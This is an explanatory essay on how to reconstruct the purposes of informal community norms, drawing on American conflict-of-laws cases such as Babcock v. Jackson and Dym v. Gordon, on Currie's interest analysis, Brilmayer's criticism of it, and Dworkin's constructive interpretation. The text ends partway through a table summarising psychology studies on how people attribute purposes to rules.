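# Reconstructing the purposes behind informal community norms

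## Why does settling a clash of norms require knowing what each norm is for?

An informal norm is a rule that a community expects its members to follow and enforces by approval, disapproval or exclusion, though no legislature has enacted it. Examples include rules about how close to stand to a stranger, what to wear to a funeral and how much to eat at someone else's table. When people from two communities meet, their informal norms can require opposite things, and somebody has to choose between them. Courts face the same problem when the laws of different states conflict, and one American school of thought holds that they should ask what each law is for and whether that purpose matters in the case at hand. This method is attractive for informal norms too, but few communities have written down what their customs are for.

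The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists correction, disapproving body language, gossip, ostracism and sometimes violence as ways of enforcing norms. Enforcement separates a norm from a mere regularity, although *Cultural Compass* (2026) points out that people also use the word "norm" for a group's average behaviour. In *Some Types of Law* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner gives the example of neighbours who all mow their lawns on Sunday morning. This is a social habit if they merely happen to mow then, but a social norm if they do it because they regard it as the done thing on a Sunday.

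Custom, etiquette and moral code are rough labels for kinds of informal norm. A custom is a practice that members of a community keep up because it is what people there do, such as eating a certain dish on a certain day. Etiquette is the set of rules for treating other people politely. A moral code is a set of rules that members consider it wrong, not just rude, to break, and they often think these rules bind outsiders too. Researchers disagree about how best to classify norms, and the same rule can fall under different labels in different places. For example, wasting food may be bad manners in one town and a sin in the next.

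### Currie's interest analysis

Conflict of laws is the branch of law that decides which state's rules govern a dispute connected to more than one state. Until the mid-twentieth century, American courts decided this mostly by location. The law of the place of injury governed an accident, and the law of the place where the parties made a contract governed its validity. Vázquez and Bogue write in *Choice of Law as Statutory Interpretation* (2025) that these rules provided some uniformity and predictability but also produced harsh and seemingly arbitrary results.

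The law professor Brainerd Currie thought the rules could not be fixed. His *Notes on Methods and Objectives in the Conflict of Laws* (1959) proposed that courts drop them and read each state's law for its purpose, as they already did when a statute's wording didn't settle a purely local case. The method, now called interest analysis, has five steps, in which the "forum" is the state whose court is hearing the case.

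1. The court normally applies the forum's own law.
2. If a party argues for another state's law, the court first works out what policy the forum's law expresses. It then asks whether the forum's connection to the case gives it a legitimate interest in applying that policy.
3. If necessary, the court asks the same two questions about the other state.
4. If the forum has no interest and the other state has one, the court applies the other state's law.
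5. If the forum has an interest, the court applies the forum's law, even where the other state has an interest too.

If neither state has an interest, the court applies forum law simply because that is more convenient.

Lawyers now sort cases by what these steps turn up. A false conflict is a clash in which only one community's purpose is at stake, so that a decision-maker can apply that community's norm at no cost to the other's purpose. In a true conflict both purposes are at stake. (Currie wrote of "true conflict" and "false problems"; the phrase "false conflicts" came from others.)

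Currie's example is a married woman living in Massachusetts who guarantees her husband's credit with a merchant in Maine. One of the two states enforces such promises by wives, and the other refuses to, which Currie reads as a way of protecting them. If Massachusetts is the protective state, there is a true conflict, because its purpose covers the wife, who lives there, while Maine's purpose of keeping commercial promises reliable covers the merchant. If Maine is the protective state, enforcing the promise defeats neither state's purpose, because the wife is not from Maine and Massachusetts law treats her as able to look after herself. Yet if the parties made their contract in Maine, the old location rule would require the court to apply Maine's law and void the promise. That would defeat Massachusetts's policy and help nobody whom Maine's law was meant to protect.

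For true conflicts, Currie had no such neat answer. He said only that a court should apply its own state's law, because ranking the legitimate policies of two equal states is "a political function of a very high order" for which he thought courts had neither the authority nor the information. By 1963, as Vázquez and Bogue recount, Currie had added that a court should first check whether a more moderate reading of one state's policy would remove the conflict.

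### *Babcock v. Jackson*

The New York Court of Appeals used similar reasoning in *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963). In September 1960 Georgia Babcock left Rochester, New York, for a weekend in Canada with her friends William Jackson and his wife. In Ontario Jackson apparently lost control of the car, which ran off the highway into a stone wall, and Babcock was seriously injured. She sued him for negligence in New York, where the law allowed the claim. Ontario's "guest statute", however, freed a vehicle's owner or driver from liability for a passenger's injuries unless the vehicle was in the business of carrying paying passengers. The lower courts followed the location rule, applied Ontario law because the crash happened there, and dismissed the suit.

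The Court of Appeals reversed by five votes to two. It found that New York had a policy of making careless drivers compensate their guests. It had decent evidence for this, since the legislature had repeatedly refused to pass bills limiting such claims, and the court cited examples from 1930, 1935 and 1960. It found that Ontario's guest statute existed to stop passengers and drivers from colluding in fraudulent claims against insurance companies. Ontario meant to protect its own drivers and insurers, but Jackson was a New Yorker who garaged, licensed and "undoubtedly" insured the car in New York, so even a fraudulent claim would not have harmed anyone the statute was meant to protect. A judgment for Babcock would therefore carry out New York's policy at no loss to Ontario, a situation later called a false conflict.

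That result depends heavily on one attributed purpose, which the court took from a law journal's survey of Canadian legislation and which lawyers later disputed. The purpose also determines how far the result extends. If Jackson had lived in Ontario and had an Ontario insurer, the same purpose would have given Ontario an interest in the case.

The court said that Ontario's law could still apply to other issues. If the dispute had been about whether Jackson was driving properly, Ontario would have had the predominant concern, because a place has an interest in how people behave on its roads. Many courts have built on this distinction. Reppy, in *Codifying Interest Analysis in the Torts Chapter of a New Conflicts Restatement*, describes them applying the law of the parties' common home when the issue is who bears a loss rather than how people should act.

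Judge Van Voorhis dissented. The majority had also relied on phrases like "center of gravity" and "grouping of contacts", which he called catchwords that define no principle of law. He asked what would happen if a car's passengers came from several states, each with a different rule about suing the driver. This is a fair question for informal norms too, since a dinner party can easily include guests from four communities.

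Interest analysis has lost support since then. Vázquez and Bogue report that about a fifth of US states still follow the location rules, and that most of the modern approaches used in the others have roots in Currie's work. But federal courts have almost entirely abandoned the method. The American Law Institute's draft of a new Restatement, an influential summary of the law for judges, keeps the idea that choosing a law means interpreting it but mostly drops the search for purposes. Critics object partly that judges should not invent a purpose for a legislature that was silent. This objection has less force against someone interpreting table manners, because they are not usurping a legislature's role, but the worry about evidence is stronger in that case.

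### What statutes and customs leave behind

A court looking for a statute's purpose can consult recorded legislative debates, committee reports and sometimes a preamble that sets out the problem. As *Babcock* showed, rejected bills can be informative too. These sources don't guarantee an answer. Gardner observes that members of a parliament who vote for the same bill invariably have diverse and conflicting intentions about its meaning and effect, and some may have none at all. Still, the court has an authoritative text, enacted by an identifiable body that set out to change the law.

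A custom has neither. Gardner's contrast concerns customary law, chiefly the practices of judges and other officials, but most of it applies to custom in general. People make a custom by what they do, so no wording of it is authoritative, and any statement of the rule has to fit their behaviour. They usually make it by accident and without a joint plan, since each of the many people involved is only trying to follow a rule that seems to exist already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* reports a similar view, which compares a system of norms to a grammar because it determines what is acceptable and nobody designed it. If "purpose" means the founders' aim, which is only one of its senses, a custom may never have had one.

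The remaining evidence of a norm's purpose is what members do and say. An observer can record who keeps the custom and in whose company, which breaches members punish and which they let pass, and what tends to happen as a result. Members will often give a reason when a child or a stranger asks for one. In some communities, generations of scholars have left written arguments about the rules. Much of this evidence is compatible with more than one purpose.

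A second gap matters most when communities meet. An investigator may establish what a rule is for among the people who normally follow it and still not know how far it reaches. Brilmayer (1980), in *Interest Analysis and the Myth of Legislative Intent*, objected that legislatures, in the vast majority of cases, have no actual intent about whether a statute covers events or people beyond the state's borders. Customs have the same gap. Gardner notes that when a new situation arises close to the ones a custom already covers, only what people do next settles whether the custom applies. A guest abroad may be such a situation. An interpreter must therefore infer a statute's reach even when its purpose is documented, and usually has to infer both for a custom.

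### The guest who leaves food

In a hypothetical case, community A expects guests to leave a little food on the plate, while community B expects them to finish it. A guest from A dining at the home of someone from B cannot follow both norms.

We can assume for now that B's norm is meant to show the cook that the food was welcome. The cook is from B and is sitting at the table, so B's purpose is at stake. Is A's purpose also at stake?

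Perhaps people in A leave food to reassure hosts that they served enough, since hosts there take an empty plate as a sign that the guest is still hungry. Tonight's host doesn't need that reassurance, because people in B take an empty plate as a compliment. Following A's norm would then serve no purpose at this meal, so the conflict is false and the guest should finish the food.

Leaving food might instead train A's members in restraint. That purpose concerns the guest, who is a member of A wherever the meal takes place, and finishing the plate would work against it. Both communities now have something at stake, so the conflict is true, even though only the purpose attributed to A's norm has changed.

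B's norm is open to the same treatment. If it exists to teach B's own members thrift, B has little reason to care what a visitor does with the last potato. Two candidate purposes on each side give every outcome the method allows:

| | B's norm is for thanking the cook | B's norm is for teaching B's members thrift |
|---|---|---|
| **A's norm is for reassuring hosts** | False conflict: finish the food | Neither community has a stake |
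| **A's norm is for training A's members in restraint** | True conflict | False conflict: leave some food |

Currie's fifth step might settle the true conflict without asking what each norm is for. If the host's dining room is the forum, B's norm prevails because the forum applies its own rule. But A's purpose then gives way, a loss the guest did not face in the false conflict. The analogy is also shaky, because a court has a duty to the state that set it up, whereas a friend whom the guest asks for advice may owe nothing to either community.

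Whether two norms conflict also depends on how broadly the interpreter describes their purposes. Currie praised Nebraska for changing its approach to small loans. The state had refused to enforce out-of-state loans at interest rates somewhat above its own limit, as if its policy were to protect residents from any rate above that exact figure. Later it accepted them where the other state's law was "similar in principle", on the view that the policy was to keep rates within a reasonable range. The first reading of A's norm allows a similarly broad description. If leaving food is for putting the host at ease, then finishing the food at B's table achieves A's purpose, and the two norms hardly conflict.

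The opposite can happen with a moral code. If A's members believe that everyone ought to show restraint at table, A may claim a stake in every meal anywhere. Vázquez and Bogue raise this problem for laws. They argue that a legislature that enacts a rule as a matter of natural justice may well want it applied universally, and that a method based on whom a law protects offers little guidance in such cases.

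### AI systems that serve many communities

An AI system with users in many countries meets such choices routinely. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of how law might guide AI behaviour, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) ask which jurisdiction's law a system should follow. The options include where the system operates, where its servers are, and where its developer, its deployer, its user or the people it affects are located. They also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users have the authority to decide. Like the site of the crash in *Babcock*, each of these locations identifies a community without showing whether the purpose of that community's law is at stake. Choosing a jurisdiction would also leave most of a community's values unaddressed, since, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge, law encodes only a small subset of them.

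Sometimes only a fact is missing. In *Position* (2026), a user asks "Is this contract enforceable?" without naming a jurisdiction. The system can guess it from the user's location, language or earlier messages, but asking is better. The paper also treats date formats and dietary defaults as local conventions that a system should simply match. The dinner guest's problem is harder because everyone at the table already knows where they are and what both rules say.

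Current systems can fail at an earlier step, working out which norms are in force. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, placed language-model agents in a community debate where made-up norms governed who could take part, so that the agents could not rely on norms from training. The baseline agents failed to learn the norms even when doing so would have improved their accuracy.

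## How reliably do courts find the purpose of a written rule?

For ten years after *Babcock*, judges in New York and California repeatedly disagreed about the purpose of guest statutes, which stop a non-paying passenger from suing a careless driver. Statutes have a text, a date and a legislature that left some record of its work, so their purposes should be easier to find than those of informal norms.

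### Three purposes for Colorado's statute

Rhoda Dym and Morris Gordon were New Yorkers who met as summer students at the University of Colorado in 1959. Gordon was giving Dym a lift to a class in Longmont when he missed a stop sign and hit another car. Dym sued him in New York, where the law allowed her claim. Colorado's guest statute let a passenger sue only if the driver had caused the accident on purpose, was drunk or had shown "willful and wanton disregard" for others. Both sides agreed that Gordon had only been careless.

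Dym should have won under *Babcock*'s reasoning, since the driver, passenger and insurance policy all came from New York, but she lost by four votes to three. Burke (1965), in *Dym v. Gordon*, attributed three purposes to Colorado's statute: protecting Colorado drivers and their insurers from fraudulent claims, preventing suits by "ungrateful guests", and giving injured people in other cars first claim on the careless driver's assets. The driver's money is limited, so whatever the passenger collects may leave less for those people.

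That last purpose separated the case from *Babcock*. Jackson had hit a stone wall, but Gordon had hit a car with people in it, so Colorado had an interest in the outcome and a false conflict became a true one. The majority then preferred Colorado's law because Dym and Gordon had been living and had formed their relationship there. The extra purpose gave the court a reason to consider Colorado's law but did not decide the case alone.

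The majority cited no source for any of the three purposes. Judge Fuld, dissenting, cited Colorado decisions for fraud prevention and another for the dislike of ungrateful guests, but could find no Colorado pronouncement hinting at a concern for people in other cars. Fuld also argued that, even if that last purpose were real, Colorado could properly pursue it only for its own claimants, and the other driver was from Kansas.

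| Purpose attributed to Colorado's statute | Evidence in the opinions | At stake in *Dym*? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting Colorado drivers and insurers from fraud | Colorado decisions, cited by the dissent | No: the driver and the insurance were from New York |
| Preventing suits by ungrateful guests | A Colorado decision, cited by the dissent | Doubtful: the host was a New Yorker |
| Giving people in other cars first claim on the driver's assets | None | Yes for the majority; no for the dissent |

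*In Defense of the Colorado Guest Statute* (Wormwood, 1958) supports Fuld on the evidence. Wormwood, a Denver lawyer, collected every reason for the law that seemed worth giving. One came from Colorado's Supreme Court, which said in 1947 that guest statutes were meant to stop claims by people with "no moral right to recompense", such as hitchhikers who tried to profit from soft-hearted motorists. Another came from a Colorado judge who thought the main idea was to stop host and guest from conniving against the insurer, but considered this a bad reason and the statute unconstitutional. The article does not mention people in other cars, although Wormwood sat on the board of a federation of insurance lawyers and would have had good reason to bring up such a sympathetic group.

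The court explained Colorado's statute in 1947, sixteen years after the legislature passed it. The explanation is good evidence of how Colorado's judges understood the law at that time, but only indirect evidence of what the legislators wanted.

### The court changes its mind

Catharina Tooker, a New Yorker studying at Michigan State University, died in 1964 when a classmate's sports car overturned on the way to Detroit. The classmate, Marcia Lopez, was also a New Yorker and also died. Her father had registered and insured the car in New York. Michigan's guest statute allowed a passenger to sue only for gross negligence or willful misconduct.

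In *Tooker v. Lopez* (Keating, 1969), the court could easily have distinguished *Dym*, because nobody in another car was hurt. But in 1966 it had already refused to apply Ontario's guest statute after a two-car collision much like the one in *Dym*. Keating therefore admitted that the earlier reading of Colorado's statute was "mistaken". That reading ignored the statute's history and did not fit its exception for gross negligence. If the aim was to save the driver's money for people in other cars, it makes little sense to give a guest a share whenever the driver had been especially reckless, because the money is just as limited in that case.

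This is a good argument against the other-cars purpose, but it gives weaker support to the purpose Keating kept, preventing fraud. Keating thought the exception helped by giving guests more to prove. That is possible, though friends willing to lie about carelessness might also lie about recklessness. The exception fits the ungrateful-guest purpose at least as well, since few people would call it ungrateful to sue a host who drove drunk.

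Burke, concurring in *Tooker*, accepted that the court had overruled *Dym* but regretted it. He thought *Dym* expressed a policy of not always rejecting another state's guest statute when the defendant was a New Yorker. That policy may be sensible, but it is New York's and does not explain why Colorado passed its guest statute.

Judge Breitel, one of three dissenters, wrote that judges have limited information and wisdom for speculating about other states' policies, and that interpreting their own state's statutes is hard enough. In *Neumeier v. Kuehner* (1972), the New York Court of Appeals quoted the law professor Willis Reese, who said that a purpose of Ontario's guest statute was to protect owners and drivers from ungrateful guests. Nine years earlier, in *Babcock*, the court had attributed a different purpose to the same statute, preventing fraud.

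The court would probably have decided *Babcock* the same way under either purpose, because Jackson was not an Ontario driver and had no Ontario insurer. Mistaking a rule's purpose does little harm if the wrong purpose protects roughly the same people as the right one. The other-cars purpose mattered in *Dym* because it extended the rule's protection to a new group.

### Testing a purpose against a rule's boundaries

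The method in Keating's argument about gross negligence works for other rules too. It compares the cases the actual rule covers with the cases a rule with the proposed purpose would cover. If the two differ a lot, the proposed purpose is suspect.

California's Supreme Court examined a statute's purposes at length in *Brown v. Merlo* (Tobriner, 1973) because a constitutional claim required it. Ralph Brown was a passenger in a jeep that crossed the center line of a highway and hit an embankment in 1967. California's guest statute blocked his negligence claim, and he argued that it denied him the equal protection of the laws. A law that treats groups differently must at least do so in a way rationally related to its purpose, so the court had to compare the statute's coverage with the two purposes that courts and scholars usually gave for it.

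Protecting hospitality explained the statute poorly. California hosts owed ordinary care to guests in their homes, so it was unclear why generosity should excuse carelessness mainly in vehicles. (Similar statutes covered planes and motorboats.) A 1961 amendment had also barred claims by owners injured while someone else drove their car, which protected a guest who was driving from a suit by the host. Tobriner took this as evidence that, by 1961 at least, the legislature cared more about collusion than about hospitality.

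But preventing collusion didn't fit the statute well either. The theory was that a driver who gives someone a free ride is probably a friend, and might falsely admit fault so that the friend can collect from the insurer. Yet the statute barred claims by hitchhikers, who are usually strangers, and allowed claims by friends who shared the costs of a car pool. The statute was also easy to evade, since people prepared to lie about fault could lie about whether the passenger had paid.

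Other limits on the statute fitted neither purpose. It applied only "during the ride", "in any vehicle" and "upon the highway". Courts had therefore allowed claims by a passenger who was hit by the open door of a rolling car during a stop to check the tires, and by a passenger who still had one foot on the ground. Passengers hurt on a private road could also sue, although leaving the highway doesn't make a driver less generous or less willing to lie for a friend.

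The court struck down the statute as applied to negligently injured guests. Its ruling shows that neither purpose could justify the law in 1973, but either could still have been the legislature's aim in 1929. In the late 1920s only about a fifth of drivers had liability insurance, so a guest's lawsuit often put the host's own money at risk. By the early 1970s nearly 85 percent had it. California's property owners also owed social guests less care than customers in 1929, so the rule for cars stood out less then. Anyone using the boundary test to find the founders' aim has to use the boundaries and circumstances of the founders' time.

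Bad fit can also come from compromise. Vázquez and Bogue stress that legislators balance several policies, many of which conflict, and seldom enact any one in full. An odd exception may have been added to win somebody's vote.

The investigator may instead have tested the wrong possible purposes. Tobriner cites the torts scholar William Prosser's account of guest statutes as the result of persistent lobbying by liability insurers. If the aim was to save insurers money, barring honest claims along with false ones is not a defect. O'Hara and Ribstein argue more generally in *Interest Groups, Contracts, and Interest Analysis* that assuming a public purpose is a poor way to find a legislature's real intent.

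With enough ingenuity, though, someone can think up a purpose to fit any set of boundaries. Tobriner refused to consider purposes that were merely "conceivable" and that a court could reach only by straining its imagination. So besides a good fit, we need some independent reason to believe that people actually had the purpose.

Guest statutes may be unusually messy, and Juenger complained in *Choice of Law* that interest analysts favored obsolete topics like these. But the next objection applies to statutes generally.

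### Brilmayer's argument

The point that legislatures seldom have any intent about a law's territorial reach was only the start of Brilmayer's argument against interest analysis:

1. Without that intent, interest analysis cannot claim to carry out what legislators actually wanted.
2. Its supporters therefore have to rely on constructive intent, which is what a rational legislature would want if it thought about the question.
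3. A rational legislature would not obviously want interest analysis, which is unpredictable and parochial. Nor is it clear that a law's purpose at home can by itself settle a conflict with another state's law.
4. When legislatures do write rules about conflicts, they ordinarily don't follow the interest analysts' approach.

Currie's case of the married woman who guarantees her husband's debt shows that a law's purpose doesn't settle whom the law covers. Suppose Massachusetts makes such promises unenforceable, and that this protects wives, as Currie believed. Vázquez and Bogue think it more likely kept wives subservient, but they point out that even on Currie's view, the legislature weighed wives' interests against creditors' with only local cases in mind. It might have struck a different balance for creditors from Maine, who can take their business elsewhere. So even if everyone agrees on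 the purpose, it doesn't follow that the legislature wanted the law to cover every Massachusetts wife who deals with out-of-state creditors.

They also argue that the purpose Currie finds in the Massachusetts law depends on which other law he compares it with. The law looks like protection for wives next to Maine's law, which enforces the promises. If New Hampshire voided the promises and also fined anyone who tried to obtain one, the Massachusetts law would look lenient toward creditors next to New Hampshire's, even though its text and history had not changed.

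Brilmayer's fourth step is the easiest to check. The American Law Institute's *Choice-of-Law Analysis* (2022), part of its draft third Restatement, gives examples of legislatures limiting their laws to deaths "caused in this state", work "performed in this state" or goods "delivered in this state". These limits support Brilmayer because they depend on where something happened, while Currie would often ask where the person the law protects lives. But the draft also describes a Texas rule close to what Currie would have chosen, under which Texas law governs insurance contracts payable to Texas residents. The drafters picked these examples to explain a distinction, so they can't show how common each kind is.

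Herma Hill Kay, who had been Currie's student and Brilmayer's teacher, defended interest analysis and in 1989 denied that Currie had ever meant to base it on legislative intent. Other defenders say that using a law's purpose to decide its reach is an ordinary part of judging, and that a law should bind courts only as far as its reasons support it.

Kay's reading of Currie is hard to reconcile with a passage from 1961, quoted by Vázquez and Bogue, in which Currie told courts to decide as they believe the legislature would have decided "had it foreseen the problem". Kay's reply is stronger as a defense of the method, because the method no longer needs an intention that nobody had. But the reply changes the meaning of "purpose" from the founders' aim to the best justification for the rule. Under that meaning, evidence about what Colorado's legislators wanted can't settle a dispute like the one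 between Burke and Fuld, who would have to argue about which justification is better.

### The draft Restatement's way around the problem

In *Tooker*, Judge Fuld suggested that the court had learned enough about the policies behind guest statutes to replace case-by-case inquiry with a few rules. One was that if the driver and passenger live in the same state and the car is registered there, that state's law should govern the care the driver owes. A judge can apply this rule without any theory of the purpose of Colorado's guest statute.

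The third Restatement does much the same for the whole subject. Under the American Law Institute's *Nature and Development of Choice of Law* (2022), a court first identifies the laws that cover the facts and then, if they conflict, decides which has priority.

If neither the legislature nor the state's highest court has settled a law's reach, a judge may presume that it is broad, covering everyone and everything within the state's borders and events elsewhere that involve the state's residents. The American Law Institute reasons that a mistaken presumption will probably do no harm, because its priority rules won't favor a state with only a marginal interest.

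When a statute is silent on this point, the United States Supreme Court presumes the opposite. As Vázquez and Bogue explain, it treats a federal statute as purely domestic unless Congress has indicated otherwise. Such presumptions make results more consistent and let legislators predict what will happen if they stay silent, but they don't reveal what legislators had in mind.

Purposes still matter in the draft in two ways. The drafters derived their priority rules partly from states' interests, so they did much of the reasoning about purposes before any particular case arose. And a judge may apply different states' laws to different issues, but shouldn't separate two rules that are closely connected in purpose, or apply a rule without the one meant to balance it. To avoid this, the judge has to know what both rules are for.

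Brilmayer and Listwa (2018) criticize the design, arguing that an inquiry into the scope of each state's statutes is incompatible with a comprehensive set of rules. They also object that the drafters have no authority to interpret any state's law. Roosevelt and Jones (2018), in *The Draft Restatement (Third) of Conflict of Laws*, reply that this objection could apply to every Restatement. Scholars disagree even when a legislature explicitly states a law's scope. Roosevelt (2025), in *Choice of Law and Statutory Specifications of Scope*, defends the draft's position that courts should follow such statements, against critics who would have courts ignore them.

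### What is harder about customs

The boundary test can also be applied to unwritten norms. In the earlier example, members of community A leave a little food on the plate. An observer could check whether they also do this when they eat alone. If they leave food only when someone else has cooked, the norm's purpose is more likely to be reassuring hosts than teaching members restraint.

But a custom has no rejected bills or lobbying records to supply the independent evidence that Tobriner wanted. It usually has no equivalent of a state's highest court either. Under the draft Restatement, judges elsewhere are to accept such a court's reading of its own state's law, but two members of A may disagree about leaving food without anyone having the authority to correct them. With the Restatement's shortcut, an adviser could presume that both communities' norms cover the dinner, but would still need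 an accepted rule for deciding which has priority.

A rule's purpose is also harder to find when nobody knows when the rule began. Historians know that California passed its guest statute in 1929, so they can compare it with the insurance and tort law of that time. If nobody knows when people in A began leaving food, nobody can say whether food was scarce then or whether the custom once had exceptions that have since disappeared.

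The lack of a text may be the worst of these problems, because it weakens the boundary test. The statute contained the gross-negligence exception whatever Burke or Keating thought the statute was for. With a custom, whoever looks for the purpose must also put the rule into words and decide which behavior counts as following it. Suppose a child in A leaves half a potato at a family meal. An observer who thinks the norm is for reassuring hosts may put this down to fussy eating and leave it out, while one who thinks the norm teaches restraint may count it as obedience. Each can then report that their proposed purpose fits the evidence.

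## What would count as a custom's purpose?

The purpose of a norm can mean the aim of the people who started it (the founders' aim), an effect that helps keep it going (its function), what members now take themselves to be doing when they follow it (their present understanding), or the value that would best justify having it (its best justification). Two people using different senses could therefore disagree about what leaving food on the plate is for in community A, even if they agreed on every fact about every meal there since the first guest left food, including what everyone at the table thought.

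### Founders' aim, function and present understanding

The case for the founders' aim is strongest when somebody is trying to tell us something. Almeida, Knobe and colleagues repeat an example in *Purposes in law and in life* about a mother who confuses the words "autobahn" and "ottoman". She leaves her child a note asking for the autobahn next to the sofa. The child should obviously move the ottoman, because what she meant matters more than what she wrote. A second argument applies to statutes. If legislators have the authority to make law and judges don't, judges should pursue the legislators' aims, not their own.

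Customs rarely begin as instructions or come from someone with the authority to make rules. The first guest who left a potato was probably not instructing later guests, and nobody had authorized that guest to make rules. The founders' aim matters more when a known person set the norm and members still follow it out of loyalty, as with a monastery's rule of silence at meals. But even then, the aim gets its authority from how members regard the founder today.

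A custom can have a function without having a founder. In 1949, the sociologist Robert Merton distinguished manifest functions from latent ones. Both are consequences that help a group adapt or hold together, but participants intend and recognize manifest functions and do neither with latent ones. Merton's best-known example is the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a Native American people. The ceremonies gather scattered people for a common activity, so they may have the latent function of strengthening the group. Bringing rain is the participants' aim, but it isn't a function of either kind because the ceremonies don't bring rain.

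Everyday manners may have latent functions as well. Bybee argues in *Good Manners, Gay Rights and the Law* that common courtesies confer and reinforce social standing, though someone holding a door open is probably just trying to be polite. The strongest argument for function is that it can explain why a custom survives after everyone has forgotten how it began. But an effect of a custom, such as dogs eating the food that A's guests leave, is a function only if it helps keep the custom going, which is hard to test.

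The argument for present understanding is simpler. A custom exists only as long as people keep following it, so the reasons of the people who follow it now seem to have a better claim to be its purpose than those of the dead. But it is hard to decide which facts about the present to use. Almeida and colleagues imagine a criminal statute that officials mostly use to prosecute one ethnic group, though the reasons they give always concern preventing violence. Something similar could happen in A. Members might all say that leaving food reassures the host, yet criticize only poor guests for clearing their plates. Their stated reason is evidence of their present understanding, but the pattern of criticism may point to a function they would rather not mention.

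### Dworkin's rules of courtesy

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin developed the best-justification view in *Law's Empire* (1986), where he called it constructive interpretation. His main example is an invented community whose members follow rules of courtesy, such as one requiring peasants to take off their hats to nobles. At first they treat the rules like taboos, and nobody asks what they are for or suggests changing them.

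Dworkin imagines a community whose members gradually adopt an "interpretive attitude" toward their rules of courtesy. They first assume that courtesy has a point, some interest or principle that they can state without just listing the rules. They also assume that what courtesy requires depends on this point, so they may need to extend, qualify or limit the old rules. People can hold the first assumption without the second. Chess players may believe that the rules of chess exist to make a good game, but they can't move a rook diagonally on the grounds that it would make the game more exciting.

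If the members decide that the point of courtesy is to show respect to those who deserve it, they will start arguing about who deserves it. In Dworkin's story, people may defer mainly to nobles in one period, to the old in another and to women in a third. They may also decide that respect is a matter of feeling rather than outward show. Eventually they may think it worthless, or even wrong, to respect people for belonging to a group. The point of courtesy could then become nearly the opposite of what it was, a way of keeping social relations impersonal so that nobody has to rank anybody. After that, the arguments may die down, and people may go back to following the rules mechanically.

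Christie, in *Dworkin's "Empire"*, a review of the book, sets out the three stages into which Dworkin divides this process:

1. The interpreter identifies the rules and behavior that people roughly agree are part of the practice.
2. The interpreter proposes a general justification for the main elements, which means giving a reason why a practice of that shape is worth having.
3. The interpreter adjusts the requirements of the practice so that they serve the justification better.

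At the second stage, a proposed purpose has to do well on two tests, fit and justification. Fit is how well the purpose accounts for the practice as people have actually followed it, and justification is how valuable the purpose would be. Dworkin says that someone who loves equality can't honestly claim that courtesy requires people to share their wealth, because the history and shape of the practice rule this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretivism* describes one common reading, in which fit is a threshold that excludes purposes the interpreter has made up, and moral appeal then decides among the rest.

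In A, for example, feeding the poor would be an excellent reason to leave food, but it fits badly if hosts throw the leftovers away. Insulting the cook might fit the behavior alone, but it's a terrible reason to have a custom. Reassuring hosts does reasonably well on both tests.

An advantage of Dworkin's approach is that it makes sense of criticism from inside a community. It allows a member who disagrees with the majority about a custom's purpose to be right. If the purpose were whatever most members think it is, that member would have to be wrong.

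### Does the interpreter find the value or add it?

Dworkin described constructive interpretation as "imposing purpose on an object or practice", and critics objected to that. Levenbook, in *The Sustained Dworkin*, considers a critic who calls some lines of a play mistakes because the play would be better without them. Levenbook argues that this critic is improving the play rather than interpreting it.

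Part of Dworkin's answer is that a proposed purpose must fit the practice, since an interpreter who ignores too much of a practice has invented a new one. This still leaves interpreters considerable freedom, because Dworkin accepts that they must rely on their own convictions about how much fit is enough.

He also denies that looking for an author's intention avoids value judgments. He accepts that an insight can belong to an artist's intention even if the artist never thought of it, provided the artist would have recognized and endorsed it. To guess what a dead playwright would have endorsed, we have to rely partly on our sense of which reading makes the play better. That seems right about dead playwrights, but we can ask the people of A what they endorse.

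Levenbook mainly objects to the first stage. Dworkin begins from practices that people agree are legal, but he treats none of them as fixed and lets a later stage reject some as mistakes. Levenbook asks why they were the right place to start. Dworkin replies that rough agreement is enough to start the argument. For a custom, this reply is reasonable in central cases, such as a guest at a formal dinner in A, but weak for the child eating at home who leaves half a potato.

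The method also has trouble with bad customs. Levenbook points out that Dworkin calls the interpretive attitude inappropriate when a legal system's practices are too evil to justify any coercion, but elsewhere allows an interpretation that puts wicked practices in their "least bad light". It's therefore unclear whether the method would assign a flattering purpose, an ugly one or none to a rule that exists to humiliate peasants.

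Another objection is that Dworkin doesn't let the participants' own views settle what their practice is for. He replies that people who argue about courtesy make claims about what courtesy requires, not about each other's opinions, so a survey of opinions would address a different question. And if participants disagree, a survey-taker would have to choose whose opinion counts as the community's.

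Postema (1987), in *"Protestant" Interpretation and Social Practices*, accepts this distinction but thinks Dworkin makes understanding too private. Dworkin describes interpreting a social practice as a conversation with oneself, in which participants look for a purpose they are comfortable ascribing to their own behavior. Postema answers that a participant in a shared practice should ask what "we" intend or believe, so other participants' interpretations count directly, though none is decisive.

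Postema's version is more useful when two communities' norms clash, because the person choosing between them may belong to neither community. Dworkin held that social scientists must take part in a practice to understand it, so an adviser would have to take part in both communities' practices before commenting on the dispute.

A good justification may also explain only part of a custom. Simmonds (1987) notes in *Imperial Visions and Mundane Practices* that raising one's hat is a convention even if it has an important moral point, since people might have bowed their heads instead. Respect can explain why a community has some such greeting without explaining why it has this one. Buss argues in *Appearing Respectful* that treating people with respect is the essential function of good manners, but doesn't claim that every rule of etiquette has this function.

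### How people ordinarily attribute purposes

Psychologists have long studied how people decide what an object is for. In some early experiments, participants read about a fictional object called a "tog", which its inventor made for catching bugs and a later owner used for collecting raindrops. They usually said it was for catching bugs. The results changed when a whole community adopted the new use. If people had made metal tubes as drinking straws but everyone now used them as wind chimes, participants tended to say the tubes were for making sounds.

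Almeida and colleagues extended this work to rules in four studies. In Study 1A, each participant read four stories and rated two possible purposes on a seven-point scale. In one story, an aristocrat, Lord Bacon, finds wartime land mines on his estate and sets fines for trespassing to protect his poor neighbors. Later he becomes prejudiced against the poor, no longer cares about the mines, and uses the rule to keep the poor out. In other versions, he builds a wall instead of making a rule, or his motives change from bad to good. In Study 1B, people with legal training read the stories about rules.

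Studies 2A and 2B removed the conflict between past and present. In the story, a city council voted unanimously to clear and ban housing on its hillsides. Some participants read that 30 members hoped to raise land values downtown and 20 hoped to protect slum residents from landslides, while others read that the protective group was the majority. The story ended by saying courts and scholars wanted to know the law's purpose, which often helps decide whether someone is liable.

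| Study | Participants | Which goal people favored | Effect of the goal's moral value |
|---|---|---|---|
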